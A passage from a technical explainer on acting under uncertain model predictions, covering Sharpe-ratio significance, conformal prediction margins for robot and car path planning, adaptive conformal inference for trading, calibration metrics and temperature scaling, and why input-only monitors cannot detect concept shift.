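Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ (kurtosis − 1) × SR²) )

Skewness is negative when the large surprises are mostly losses, and kurtosis is high when extreme months are common. If a strategy has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3 over three years and its returns are normal (skewness 0, kurtosis 3), the confidence that its true ratio is above a benchmark of zero is 96 per cent. With the same Sharpe ratio but a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the confidence falls to 91 per cent.

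Counting daily readings can also overstate the amount of evidence. Sanderink's gate has 2,218 daily readings, but forecasts made on neighbouring days cover almost the same 20-day period. The paper treats them as about 111 independent observations, or 14 in the holdout.

To judge an uncertainty rule, the trader needs the error in the gap between two Sharpe ratios. Both portfolios use the same forecasts, so their luck is partly shared and cancels out. If their returns have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is:

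standard error of the gap ≈ √( [2(1 − ρ) + ½(SR₁² + SR₂²) − ρ² SR₁ SR₂] / n )

The table applies this to the results above, using two plausible values for the correlations because the papers' headline figures don't include them. All figures are annual.

| Comparison | Months | Change in Sharpe ratio | Standard error if ρ = 0.7 | Standard error if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allena, equal weights | 360 | +0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
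| Allena, value weights | 360 | +0.19 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Sanderink, full sample | 90 | −0.85 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Sanderink, holdout | 5 | −0.73 | 1.28 | 0.77 |

Allena's gain is more than two standard errors from zero if the two portfolios moved closely together, and less than two if they didn't. In his resampling tests, which use the actual returns, the confident portfolio's advantage is statistically significant. The loss from Sanderink's gate over the full sample is also hard to attribute to chance, but the holdout result could be luck. The extreme months in Sanderink's portfolio make the true error for the full sample larger than the one in the table.

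If using a language model's confidence raised a trader's Sharpe ratio from 1.0 to 1.2, and the portfolios with and without it had a correlation of 0.9, the same formula gives a wait of about 22 years before the gap would reach two standard errors. A researcher can shorten the wait by testing many independent markets, but not by testing five share indices that move together.

All these calculations assume that the researcher tested one rule. Anyone who tries many rules and reports the best will find an impressive one even if they are all useless. Among 100 independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, the best should show a ratio of about 2.5 over one year of data, but only about 0.46 over thirty years. Researchers can adjust many parts of an uncertainty rule, including the measure, the threshold, the dropout rate and what to do when a forecast fails the test.

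The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for choosing the best of several strategies by raising the benchmark, SR₀, to the level expected from the best one if all of them were useless. The correction is reliable only if every attempt is counted. Sanderink counts five candidate models, and the ungated portfolio passes easily. But this count leaves out the other lists of shares that could have been chosen, and Sanderink acknowledges that none of the paper's statistical tests correct for that. Sanderink fixed the rules before looking at the holdout results, but developed the method after seeing the kind of failure that occurs there.

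Trading costs can favour either the gated or the ungated portfolio. Sanderink's ungated portfolio replaced about 43 per cent of its holdings each month, which would cost about 1 per cent a year at 0.1 per cent per side, or 5 per cent at 0.5 per cent per side. A gate saves some of this while it is closed, but each time it closes and reopens, the trader has to sell and rebuy the long positions, and buy back and re-short the short ones. At 0.1 per cent for each of these four trades, a gate that closes and reopens six times a year adds 2.4 per cent a year in costs.

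When trading costs are high, even skipping trades at random can improve results. Suppose each trade earns 0.10 per cent on average and costs 0.15 per cent. Skipping half the trades at random then halves the expected loss. To separate the value of the uncertainty estimate from the value of trading less, a researcher can compare the uncertainty-based rule with random rules that make the same number of trades. If it doesn't beat most of them, the trader could skip the uncertainty calculation and trade less often.

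## Can the error rate of a cautious system be guaranteed?

Geifman and El-Yaniv's gate came with an upper limit on the error rate among the photographs it accepted. Conformal prediction gives a similar limit for forecasts of quantities, such as a pedestrian's position or a share's return. It puts a region around each forecast and guarantees how often the region will contain the true outcome, a frequency called coverage. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but only if new cases resemble the old ones. In traffic and markets they often don't, and much of the recent research tries to restore the guarantee when they differ.

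### Setting the margin

Suppose a network predicts where pedestrians will be in one second. In split conformal prediction, an engineer runs it on 99 cases kept out of its training data and records each error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions. For 90 per cent coverage, the engineer sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.6 metres. Every new prediction then gets a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres. For n held-out errors and a permitted miss rate δ:

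margin = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The proof depends only on how the errors rank. Together, the new case's error and the 99 held-out errors make 100. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error, and the pedestrian is inside the circle.

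This argument doesn't depend on how the network works. A network that always predicts that pedestrians will stand still makes larger errors, so its circle is wider, but its coverage is still 90 per cent. Exchangeability is the assumption that is hard to meet. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy it, but daily share returns don't, because volatile days come in clusters that shuffling would break up.

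The guarantee holds only on average across situations. If the circle contains the pedestrian 97.5 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at night, and a fifth of the cases are at night, overall coverage is still exactly 90 per cent. One remedy is to divide each held-out error by the model's uncertainty estimate before sorting, then multiply the margin by the estimate for the new case, so that uncertain forecasts get wider regions. When Sanderink did this for share rankings, the gap in coverage between groups of forecasts fell from 20.2 to 4.4 percentage points in the version a trader could have used. However, the eight position rules based on the width of these better intervals brought no clear gain.

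The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets the engineer might have collected. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that an engineer usually has only one set and reuses it for every later prediction. With 99 errors, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true coverage is below about 85 per cent. With 1,999 errors, there is the same chance that it is below about 89 per cent.

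### Keeping a car out of the regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, turned these regions into constraints on a planner. A recurrent network predicts each pedestrian's path, and the planner may choose a path for the car only if, at every step:

distance to the predicted position ≥ safety distance + margin

With a safety distance of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.6 metres, the car must stay at least 1.1 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. If the pedestrian is then within 0.6 metres of that position, the car is still at least 0.5 metres away from the pedestrian. The car carries out the first step of the plan, observes the pedestrians again and makes a new plan.

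A trip has many steps, and a failure at any of them could lead to a crash. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the permitted failure rate equally among the steps. With 20 steps and a permitted rate of 5 per cent, each step may fail 0.25 per cent of the time and so needs 99.75 per cent coverage. The chance of at least one failure is then at most 20 × 0.25, or 5 per cent, even if the failures are related. However, a finite margin requires at least 399 held-out trajectories, and with exactly 399 the margin is the largest error among them.

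*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the split by recording only the largest error in each trajectory and computing one margin from those errors. This needs far fewer trajectories, but it makes the margin as wide for the next step as for the last one, which is usually the hardest to predict.

| Permitted failure rate for a 20-step trip | Fewest trajectories, budget split over steps | Fewest trajectories, one error per trip |
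|---|---|---|
| 10% | 199 | 9 |
| 5% | 399 | 19 |
| 1% | 1,999 | 99 |
| One in a million | 19,999,999 | 999,999 |

The experiments use some of the higher failure rates in the table, but a car on public roads would need a much lower one. A fleet that passed pedestrians 10,000 times a day with a 5 per cent failure rate could violate its safety distance 500 times a day. Most of those failures would not be collisions, but the guarantee would not limit the number that were.

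In the first experiment by Lindemann and colleagues, a simulated robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps, using margins around their predicted positions calculated from 2,000 held-out trajectories. The resulting regions contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6 per cent), above the target of 95 per cent. The excess comes partly from splitting the error budget across the steps, which allows for the worst case, where each failure falls in a different trajectory. In practice, a pedestrian who is far from the predicted position at one step is probably still far from it at the next, so many failures fall in the same few trajectories and the margins were wider than necessary.

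Replanning made up for some of this. A robot that fixed its whole path at the start had an average cost of 414, and one that replanned at every step had 367, about 11 per cent less, with the same guarantee. The cost mainly penalises speed, which stands in for distance travelled. There was no comparison with a robot that ignored the regions, so these figures don't show how much the guarantee itself reduces progress.

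The second experiment put a car at a junction with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs. This fits the 5 per cent target, but the proof doesn't fully cover the experiment. The team had only 1,500 held-out trajectories, so it split the 5 per cent error budget over 30 planning steps. Each run had 60 steps, which raises the limit for a whole run to 10 per cent. The team also used the smallest margin found at any time for each prediction distance, and let the planner violate the constraints slightly when it would otherwise have had no plan. The car couldn't plan the whole 30 seconds in advance because the regions left no permitted path.

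### When pedestrians react to the car

The proof also assumes that the car's movements don't affect the pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true if the car drives conservatively. But suppose an engineer records pedestrians around a car that passes close to them, computes the margins and programs the car to keep further away. Pedestrians may now step into the road where they used to wait. The recorded errors would then no longer resemble the new ones, and computing new margins would change the car's behaviour again.

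Binny and Dixit address this by recomputing the margins until they settle. The car first drives without margins, the engineer computes margins from what happens, the car drives with those, and the cycle repeats. They prove that this process converges if the pedestrians' behaviour and the margins are not too sensitive to each other. For example, if changing the margin by 1 metre alters behaviour enough to change the next margin by at most 0.5 metres, the successive changes shrink to at most 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres. In simulations with two or three moving agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. However, the guarantee applies only after the process has settled, and the car has to drive among people to reach that point.

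Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee in every round. They start with a margin wide enough to be safe however the car drives, and narrow it gradually. After each round, they compute the ordinary conformal margin q from the new recordings and add an allowance for how far the pedestrians' paths could shift when the car changes its plan. If κ is the largest possible shift for each metre of change in the margin, and q is smaller than the old margin, the new margin satisfies:

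new margin = q + κ × (old margin − new margin), which gives (q + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated drones, the old margin was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.82 metres. After five rounds, the margin was about 1 metre.

They also simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. Their method kept coverage at the 90 per cent target in every round. When they recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell close to zero in the early rounds and then recovered. A margin calibrated once, on pedestrians who didn't react, also had coverage close to zero because it was too small, at 0.54 compared with the 0.78 their method settled on.

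This is good evidence that ignoring reactions can destroy coverage, but weaker evidence about collisions. In the drone test, every method, including those without a valid guarantee, avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. The proposed method also needs a known limit on how strongly people react. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may start walking because the car slowed very slightly. A limit that allowed for this would make κ so large that the margin could hardly shrink.

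Other shifts are not caused by the car. *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops conformal planning for traffic where density, visibility or social norms differ from the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues had already suggested widening the margin enough to cover every distribution within some distance of the recorded one. The engineer has to choose that distance before knowing how different the new traffic will be, and the guarantee fails if the distance is too small.

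### Adjusting the margin after each miss

A trader learns the outcome of each forecast soon afterwards and can use it to correct the next margin. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the miss rate they put into the conformal formula. If α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used on day t, and miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise:

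α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

They set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.005. A miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A day without a miss raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine such days cancel one miss.

They tested the method on the volatility of shares, measured by the square of each day's return. The forecasts came from a standard volatility model refitted on the previous 1,250 trading days. With a fixed α_t, coverage averaged over two years drifted far from 90 per cent for some shares, and the intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. The paper's main chart shows only four of the 12 shares, chosen because the fixed method failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

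The long-run guarantee doesn't require exchangeability or any other assumption about the market. Whenever α_t drops below zero, the method makes the interval infinite, so a miss is impossible and α_t rises again. Since α_t can never fall below −γ, adding up the daily changes gives a limit on the number of misses in T days:

misses ≤ αT + (α_1 + γ)/γ

With their settings and a target error rate of 10 per cent, the maximum number of misses in T trading days is 0.1T + 21. A trader could therefore have up to 46 misses in a year of 250 trading days, instead of the intended 25. Over ten years, the trader would have at most 271 misses, or 10.8 per cent.

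None of this helps much on the first day of a crash, because the calm days before it determine the margin. After five misses in a row, α_t has fallen only from 0.1 to 0.0775. It takes 23 misses in a row to make the interval infinite, and an infinite interval doesn't help the trader decide what to do. A 20 per cent fall also counts the same towards the limit as one that barely leaves the interval, so a trader who borrowed heavily because the interval was narrow could lose everything in a single miss.

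Intervals can have the right coverage and still be useless. A rule that gave an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would have exactly 90 per cent coverage without using any market data.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used the same update in a planner for a simulated drone that dodges a frisbee. As each true position of the frisbee becomes known, the planner checks its earlier predictions of that position and widens or narrows the region it uses for predictions made that far ahead. The guarantee is again an average over time, which is less useful for flying a drone than for trading, because being safe for the next 19 steps doesn't undo a collision.

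When the planner found a permitted path, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2 per cent of runs with a permitted failure rate of 2.5 per cent, and in all runs with a rate of 5 per cent. The planner found such a path in 83.8 per cent of runs at the lower rate and 80.9 per cent at the higher one. A simpler method, an extended Kalman filter that assumes normally distributed errors, found a path in about 97 per cent of runs and avoided the frisbee in all of them. The adaptive method's advantage was a smaller swerve. At the 2.5 per cent rate, the drone passed about 45 per cent closer to the frisbee than with the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute the planner's failures to find a path to sudden changes in the size of the regions, and suggest a backup controller for those moments.

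### Coverage after a real shift

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much coverage a fixed method lost when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted supply chains. The models predicted details of business orders, such as the payment terms or the sales office. Lee trained them on orders placed before February 2020, set the margins for 90 per cent coverage using orders from the next six months, and tested them on later orders.

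Coverage fell to between 12 and 22 per cent on three of the eight tasks, ended between 73 and 87 per cent on four, and stayed at 99.9 per cent on the last. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, so an engineer could not have used them to decide which models to withdraw. A model's reliance on its most important input was a better warning sign. Across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields, this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage.

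Some of these failures look avoidable. In at least two of the three worst cases, the most important input was the sales document number, and nearly all of these numbers were new in the later data. A trading model that relied heavily on the names of particular shares might fail similarly when new companies listed. Document numbers can't be the whole explanation, though, because a similar test on orders from before the pandemic showed much smaller losses.

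The adaptive rule restored between 48 and 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, mostly by listing far more possible answers. For one task with 459 possible answers, the typical list contained 74 to 89 per cent of them. Lee considers only one of the three models usable after the correction. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points on one task, but only from zero to 2 per cent on another.

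Tests on shares have so far been much easier. Kaya and Nguyen (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Stock Selections*, used data on 764 American shares from 2022 and 2023 to predict which would have the best and worst returns relative to their volatility. Conformal prediction gave each share a set of labels, which could contain "outperformer", "underperformer", both or neither. Coverage was close to the target for all four types of model, and most sets had a single label.

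However, Kaya and Nguyen split the data at random, so the training and test sets came from the same months. This makes the cases close to exchangeable by design, so the test provides little evidence about next year's market. They also removed shares with middling results from the test, which a trader can't do before the results are known. They report no trading returns.

Even if coverage were valid, the trader could not use it alone to work out how often a trade would be right. Suppose 100 shares get label sets with 90 per cent coverage, so ten sets leave out the correct label. Fifty of the sets contain both possible labels and can't be wrong. The other 50 contain one label each, and all ten errors are among them. If the trader acts on those 50, 20 per cent of the trades will be mistakes.

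### Guarantees for decisions

A guarantee for the decision itself would avoid this gap. Lindemann and colleagues already guarantee that the car's path keeps its safety distance with the chosen probability, if the planner finds a permitted path at every step. But they derive this guarantee from prediction regions that cover errors in every direction, including a pedestrian walking away from the road faster than predicted. Covering such errors widens the margin without making the car safer.

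*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) drops the regions and adjusts the decision rule directly. The update has the same form as the adaptive one, but replaces α_t with a setting for boldness and the miss with the loss from the last decision. Suppose a trader starts fully invested and wants the portfolio to fall by more than 2 per cent on at most 5 per cent of days. With a step size of 0.1, each bad day reduces the invested share by 9.5 percentage points, and every other day raises it by 0.5. The portfolio can't fall when nothing is invested, so over any period the trader has at most about 11 more bad days than the 5 per cent target allows, whatever the market does.

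This works only if some setting is cautious enough to bring the loss below the target within a limited time. A trader who can sell everything has such a setting, but a car may not, since stopping can itself be dangerous. Like the adaptive rule's guarantee, this guarantee applies only to the long-run average.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that wants the best result it can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. They prove that prediction sets are the right form of uncertainty for this agent, and that it should choose the action with the best worst case within the set. The sets should also depend on how good or bad the results of each action would be. If a car would drive on whether the object ahead is a shadow or a plastic bag, adding "bag" to a set that contains "shadow" doesn't change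 what the car does, but adding "pedestrian" makes it brake.

A prediction set can endanger a car's surroundings by leaving out a harmful outcome. If the chance of a pedestrian is 0.04, a 95 per cent set may omit the pedestrian, and the car drives on. If a collision has a loss of 1,000 and a needless stop has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 40 for driving on and about 1 for stopping. An engineer would need a permitted failure rate close to the braking threshold of 0.001, which requires at least 999 held-out cases from similar scenes.

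## What goes wrong when the confidence itself is wrong?

Expected-cost rules, gates and Kelly stakes all rely on the model's confidence. If a detector assigns 95 per cent confidence to pedestrian detections that are correct only 85 per cent of the time, even a sound rule will produce bad decisions. Engineers can find and mostly repair such errors if they have plenty of recorded outcomes from the conditions in which the system operates. Repairs are less reliable for rare events and new conditions, and no calculation on the inputs can reveal a change in how they relate to outcomes if the inputs themselves look the same as before.

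### Measuring and repairing calibration

To check calibration, an engineer groups past predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on its diagonal. Suppose a pedestrian detector has made 1,000 detections at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap | Confidence after repair |
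|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_m in each group:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |share right_m − confidence_m|

The expected calibration error here is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.09. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group (0.10 here).

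As with the forecaster who reports 0.53 every morning, a useless detector can be perfectly calibrated. Overall, 74.5 per cent of these detections are right, so always reporting 0.745 would give an error of zero. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. One of these is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a right detection counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It splits into three parts:

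Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

The score is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, and lower is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often detections are right, resolution measures how well the model separates likely from unlikely cases, and reliability measures miscalibration. The detector in the table scores 0.190 − 0.014 + 0.009 = 0.185. If it always reported 0.745, the overall share of correct detections, both reliability and resolution would be zero and the score would rise to 0.190.

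Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one constant, corrects the detector's confidence without retraining it. The engineer chooses the constant that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled cases kept out of training. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a score difference of 2.94. Dividing that difference by 1.6 gives 1.84, which softmax converts to a confidence of 0.86. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same constant to all three levels. Scaling lowers the expected calibration error to about 0.01 and the Brier score to 0.176, without changing the label of any detection.

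Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, and finding its single constant took a fraction of a second. A more flexible method that fitted a matrix of constants raised the error to 25.5 per cent because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images. These results depend on the held-out images and the new ones coming from the same distribution.

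When conditions change, a forecaster can recalibrate as outcomes arrive. Sanderink's portfolio gate used an index of how well recent forecasts had ranked the shares. When the index was treated as the probability that the ranking had been good, its expected calibration error was about 0.27, and its Brier score was worse than that of always reporting the base rate of 66 per cent. At each date, Sanderink refitted Platt scaling, which adjusts a score with a multiplier and an offset, using only forecasts whose outcomes were already known. This improved the Brier score from 0.266 to 0.207. The improvement was about as large in the holdout period, but that period contains only about 14 independent outcomes, so the confirmation is weak.

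Looking further back provides more outcomes, but the older ones may reflect market conditions that no longer hold. A year contains only about 12 separate 20-day periods, and a success rate of 66 per cent estimated from 12 outcomes has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### Errors that a good average hides

The most important probabilities in driving are close to zero, where errors barely change average scores. Suppose the true chance of a hazard is 0.001 and a network always reports zero. The network would never brake, yet its expected Brier score would be only 0.000001 worse than that of a network that always reports 0.001.

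Grouping predictions by confidence can hide the same error. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, so the top one contains every confidence from 0.933 to 1. A car might brake when the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.001. It should then brake if it is 0.95 sure the road is clear and drive on if it is 0.9995 sure, but both predictions fall into the top group. The logarithmic score is more sensitive because it becomes infinite if a hazard occurs after a forecast of zero, but a few rare events can then dominate it.

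An engineer can instead count hazards among the cases that the car treats as safe. As calculated earlier, the engineer needs about 3,000 cases without a hazard to support a claimed rate below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. If one hazard turns up, the total rises to about 4,700 cases, and with two hazards to about 6,300. The cases must be independent and of the kind the claim covers, so 3,000 consecutive video frames of one empty road don't count as 3,000 cases. To make the same claim separately for 20 kinds of scene, the engineer needs at least 60,000 cases.

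Temperature scaling doesn't avoid this requirement. It adjusts all probabilities, including the rare extreme ones, using a single constant determined largely by the many ordinary cases. A good fit between 0.6 and 0.95 is therefore little evidence that a probability of 0.9995 is right.

### Where overconfidence comes from

Training can make a network overconfident. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the logarithmic loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing the probability up even when the network's answer is already right. In one of the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent late in training, but the logarithmic loss rose because the probability estimates got worse.

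Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalization (a technique that speeds up training), and in networks trained with little weight decay (a technique that keeps the weights small). On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network with a 1990s design had an expected calibration error of 4.9 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for a 110-layer network. They didn't claim that these features caused the overconfidence.

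*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some of the newest image classifiers, especially those that don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. A network's size or age is therefore a poor guide to its calibration, so an engineer has to measure each network.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network almost certain of some class. These networks are built from the most common kind of unit, which computes straight-line functions joined at corners. As in the earlier bright-sky example, the network becomes so confident because a score that rises in a straight line never stops rising. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't help, since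 they still grow without limit.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the proof doesn't show how confident a network will be about any particular photograph. Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to give low confidence on noise images, and this reduced false confidence in their tests. The method may help less in a car, because the unfamiliar things a car encounters may look nothing like the noise.

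### Calibration after the data change

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well models stay calibrated under distribution shift. They distorted two collections of photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities, and compared temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles and several other methods. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions but much less well for strong ones. Good calibration on ordinary images did not usually mean good calibration on distorted ones.

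Ensembles held up best. To check whether this was only because ten networks have more parameters than one, the team doubled the number of filters in single networks. The larger networks were no better under medium or strong distortion, so the benefit probably came from averaging different networks. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain. But the ensembles' calibration also got worse as the distortion increased.

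The team's test on advertising data is closer to trading, because it uses tables of numbers and categories. They replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones and measured how well a network predicted clicks. Temperature scaling produced a worse Brier score than no adjustment. A trader who calibrates on a calm year could likewise make forecasts worse the following year, though the paper contains no market data.

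Newer results give little sign that larger models have solved this. In the experiments by Christensen and colleagues described earlier, larger networks were more accurate, but disagreement between the networks in an ensemble made up a smaller share of its uncertainty. In forecasting, Sanderink cites a 2025 finding by Wong and colleagues that evidential networks are systematically miscalibrated when volatile days come in clusters.

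Sanderink also tested whether disagreement between two share-ranking models predicted that one of them was about to do badly. At 5, 10 and 15 trading days ahead, disagreement scored 0.512, 0.497 and 0.490, where 0.5 is chance. Changes in the market data scored somewhat better, at 0.63 to 0.64. Two models that learned the same relation from the same history can agree closely, and both will be wrong when that relation stops holding.

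There is less evidence on current driving models, since companies rarely publish the calibration of the networks in their cars. The closest 2026 evidence comes from drones. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) studied software that predicts a ground vehicle's heading from a drone's camera. The software uses a prediction only if the vehicle looks large enough in the image and recent predictions have been stable. When disturbed images made the software reject most predictions, repeating the last accepted command led to severe errors.

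If the vehicle turns 2 degrees per step and the gate rejects every prediction for 20 steps, the frozen command ends up 40 degrees off. Ahmari and colleagues instead moved the command part of the way towards each rejected prediction. If the command moved a fifth of the way per step and the predictions were correct, the error would settle at about 8 degrees. When the predictions are wrong, this rule lets some of their error through, so it suits a gate that often rejects good predictions better than one that is usually right.

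### A change that the inputs can't show

Concept shift occurs when inputs look the same but their relation to outcomes has changed. A share that used to rise after good earnings might fall after equally good ones because investors now expect them. Drivers who edge forward at a junction might once have usually waited, but now pull out because local habits have changed. A model that learned the old relation will keep making the same predictions with the same confidence.

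Researchers who study data streams have long distinguished this from a change in the inputs, and Sanderink credits a 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues for the distinction. Sanderink's contribution is to state the consequence as a limit on share-ranking models and to test it. The argument takes only a few steps. Any monitor that sees only the inputs must sound its alarm for some set of inputs A. If the old and new relations are equally likely, the monitor's accuracy is:

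½ × [1 − P_old(A)] + ½ × P_new(A) = ½ × [1 + P_new(A) − P_old(A)]

An alarm that sounds 30 per cent of the time under the old relation and 50 per cent under the new one is therefore right 60 per cent of the time. If δ is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of inputs, then:

accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

In a strict concept shift, the inputs have exactly the same distribution as before, so δ is zero and every monitor that uses only the inputs is right half the time. This limit applies to dropout, ensemble disagreement and a second network that predicts errors, because they all compute their results from the inputs, and collecting more inputs doesn't help.

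Sanderink first tested a case where the inputs do change. A second model predicted an image classifier's error on each photograph, and the monitor averaged these predictions over batches of 10,000 photographs. Each of the 95 batches had a different type or severity of corruption. The average scored 0.955 at recognising batches on which the classifier's loss had more than doubled.

Sanderink then kept the same 10,000 clean photographs and changed which labels counted as correct, in 95 ways. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, but the monitor's average stayed the same, so it scored exactly 0.500. Seven other methods, including the disagreement between two networks, also scored 0.500, although each had scored at least 0.998 at judging accuracy on the corrupted batches. This result is guaranteed because none of these methods uses the labels, so changing the labels can't change their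 output. The test therefore illustrates the limit but is not independent evidence for it.

On shares, the average predicted error scored about 0.55 at recognising days when the model ranked the shares badly. Averaging also removes less noise from shares than from photographs, because shares move together. If N predictions each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the average = σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

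With 84 shares and a correlation of 0.3, the noise in the average is 56 per cent of the noise in one prediction, compared with 11 per cent if the predictions were independent. The monitor's score rose to 0.750 over the last 84 days of data, perhaps because the inputs were changing too, but that period is too short to rely on.

A monitor that uses realised outcomes isn't subject to the limit. The one behind Sanderink's portfolio gate scored 0.72 over the full sample, as mentioned earlier, and 0.75 in the holdout, which looks far better than 0.55. But the two monitors were answering different questions. The table shows how each did on both, over slightly different periods:

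| Monitor | Were the latest completed forecasts good? | Is today's ranking bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted error, from inputs | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Realised outcomes | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Much of the 0.72 comes from persistence, because neighbouring forecasts overlap. Neither monitor could do much to identify a bad ranking on the day it was made. Detecting a strict concept shift therefore requires outcomes, which may arrive too late to help with the next decision.

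Sanderink reduced the delay by checking each 20-day forecast after five days. A running total rises whenever these early results fall short of normal and never drops below zero:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + normal result − today's result − allowance)

If the normal rank correlation is 0.08 and the allowance is 0.05, each day at −0.02 adds 0.05 to the running total, so an alarm set at 0.5 sounds after ten such days. On the development data, this monitor detected only 10 of 21 breakdowns that had no visible warning in the inputs, but the slower monitor detected 5 at a similar rate of false alarms. When both detected a breakdown, the faster one typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

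Sanderink's paper-trading run in April 2026 shows how the two kinds of monitor can complement each other. A check on the inputs had already found large changes in volatility and trading volume in March. After a tariff announcement on 2 April, the model's rankings went badly wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.60 that week, but the outcome-based score was still above its first warning level. The score fell below that level a week later but never reached the level for closing the portfolio. This single episode is little evidence of how often either monitor would succeed.

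A trader can keep positions small while waiting for outcomes, which usually arrive within days or weeks. A car has no comparable way to test whether its estimate of collision risk is still right, and the first clear outcome might be a crash. But it can check some of its other predictions within a second or two, usually without a collision, such as whether a driver will wait at a junction. A fleet could therefore look for places where such predictions have started to fail, and slow down there or stop offering trips. This follows from Sanderink's argument, but the stock experiments don't show that it would prevent crashes. It also helps only with behaviour that the car can observe safely. If the meaning of a road signal changes, the operator has to update the car in advance.

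### Selecting the most confident predictions

The option that looks best tends to be one whose estimate is too favorable. This bias affects a car's planner when it compares paths, just as it affects the trader's stakes described earlier. Suppose ten paths each have a true collision probability of 0.01, and the planner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.003. The lowest estimate will average about 0.0054, although that path's true probability is still 0.01. With 100 equally risky paths, the lowest estimate falls to about 0.0025 on average, while the true risk stays the same.

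A rule that acts only on confident predictions can also favour those whose uncertainty has been underestimated. Suppose a model forecasts returns of 1 per cent with a true standard error of 1 percentage point, but estimates that error as 0.5 or 1.5 points with equal chance. A trader who tries to avoid unreliable forecasts by acting only on those at least twice their estimated standard error will accept only the forecasts whose standard error the model has put at half its true value.

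The most direct remedy is to check calibration on the selected cases. In the example with ten paths, records of the chosen paths would show that the true value is 0.01 when the estimate is near 0.0054, and the engineer could correct the estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure already does this for photographs, since it counts errors only among accepted images. For rare collisions, there may never be enough selected cases to check.

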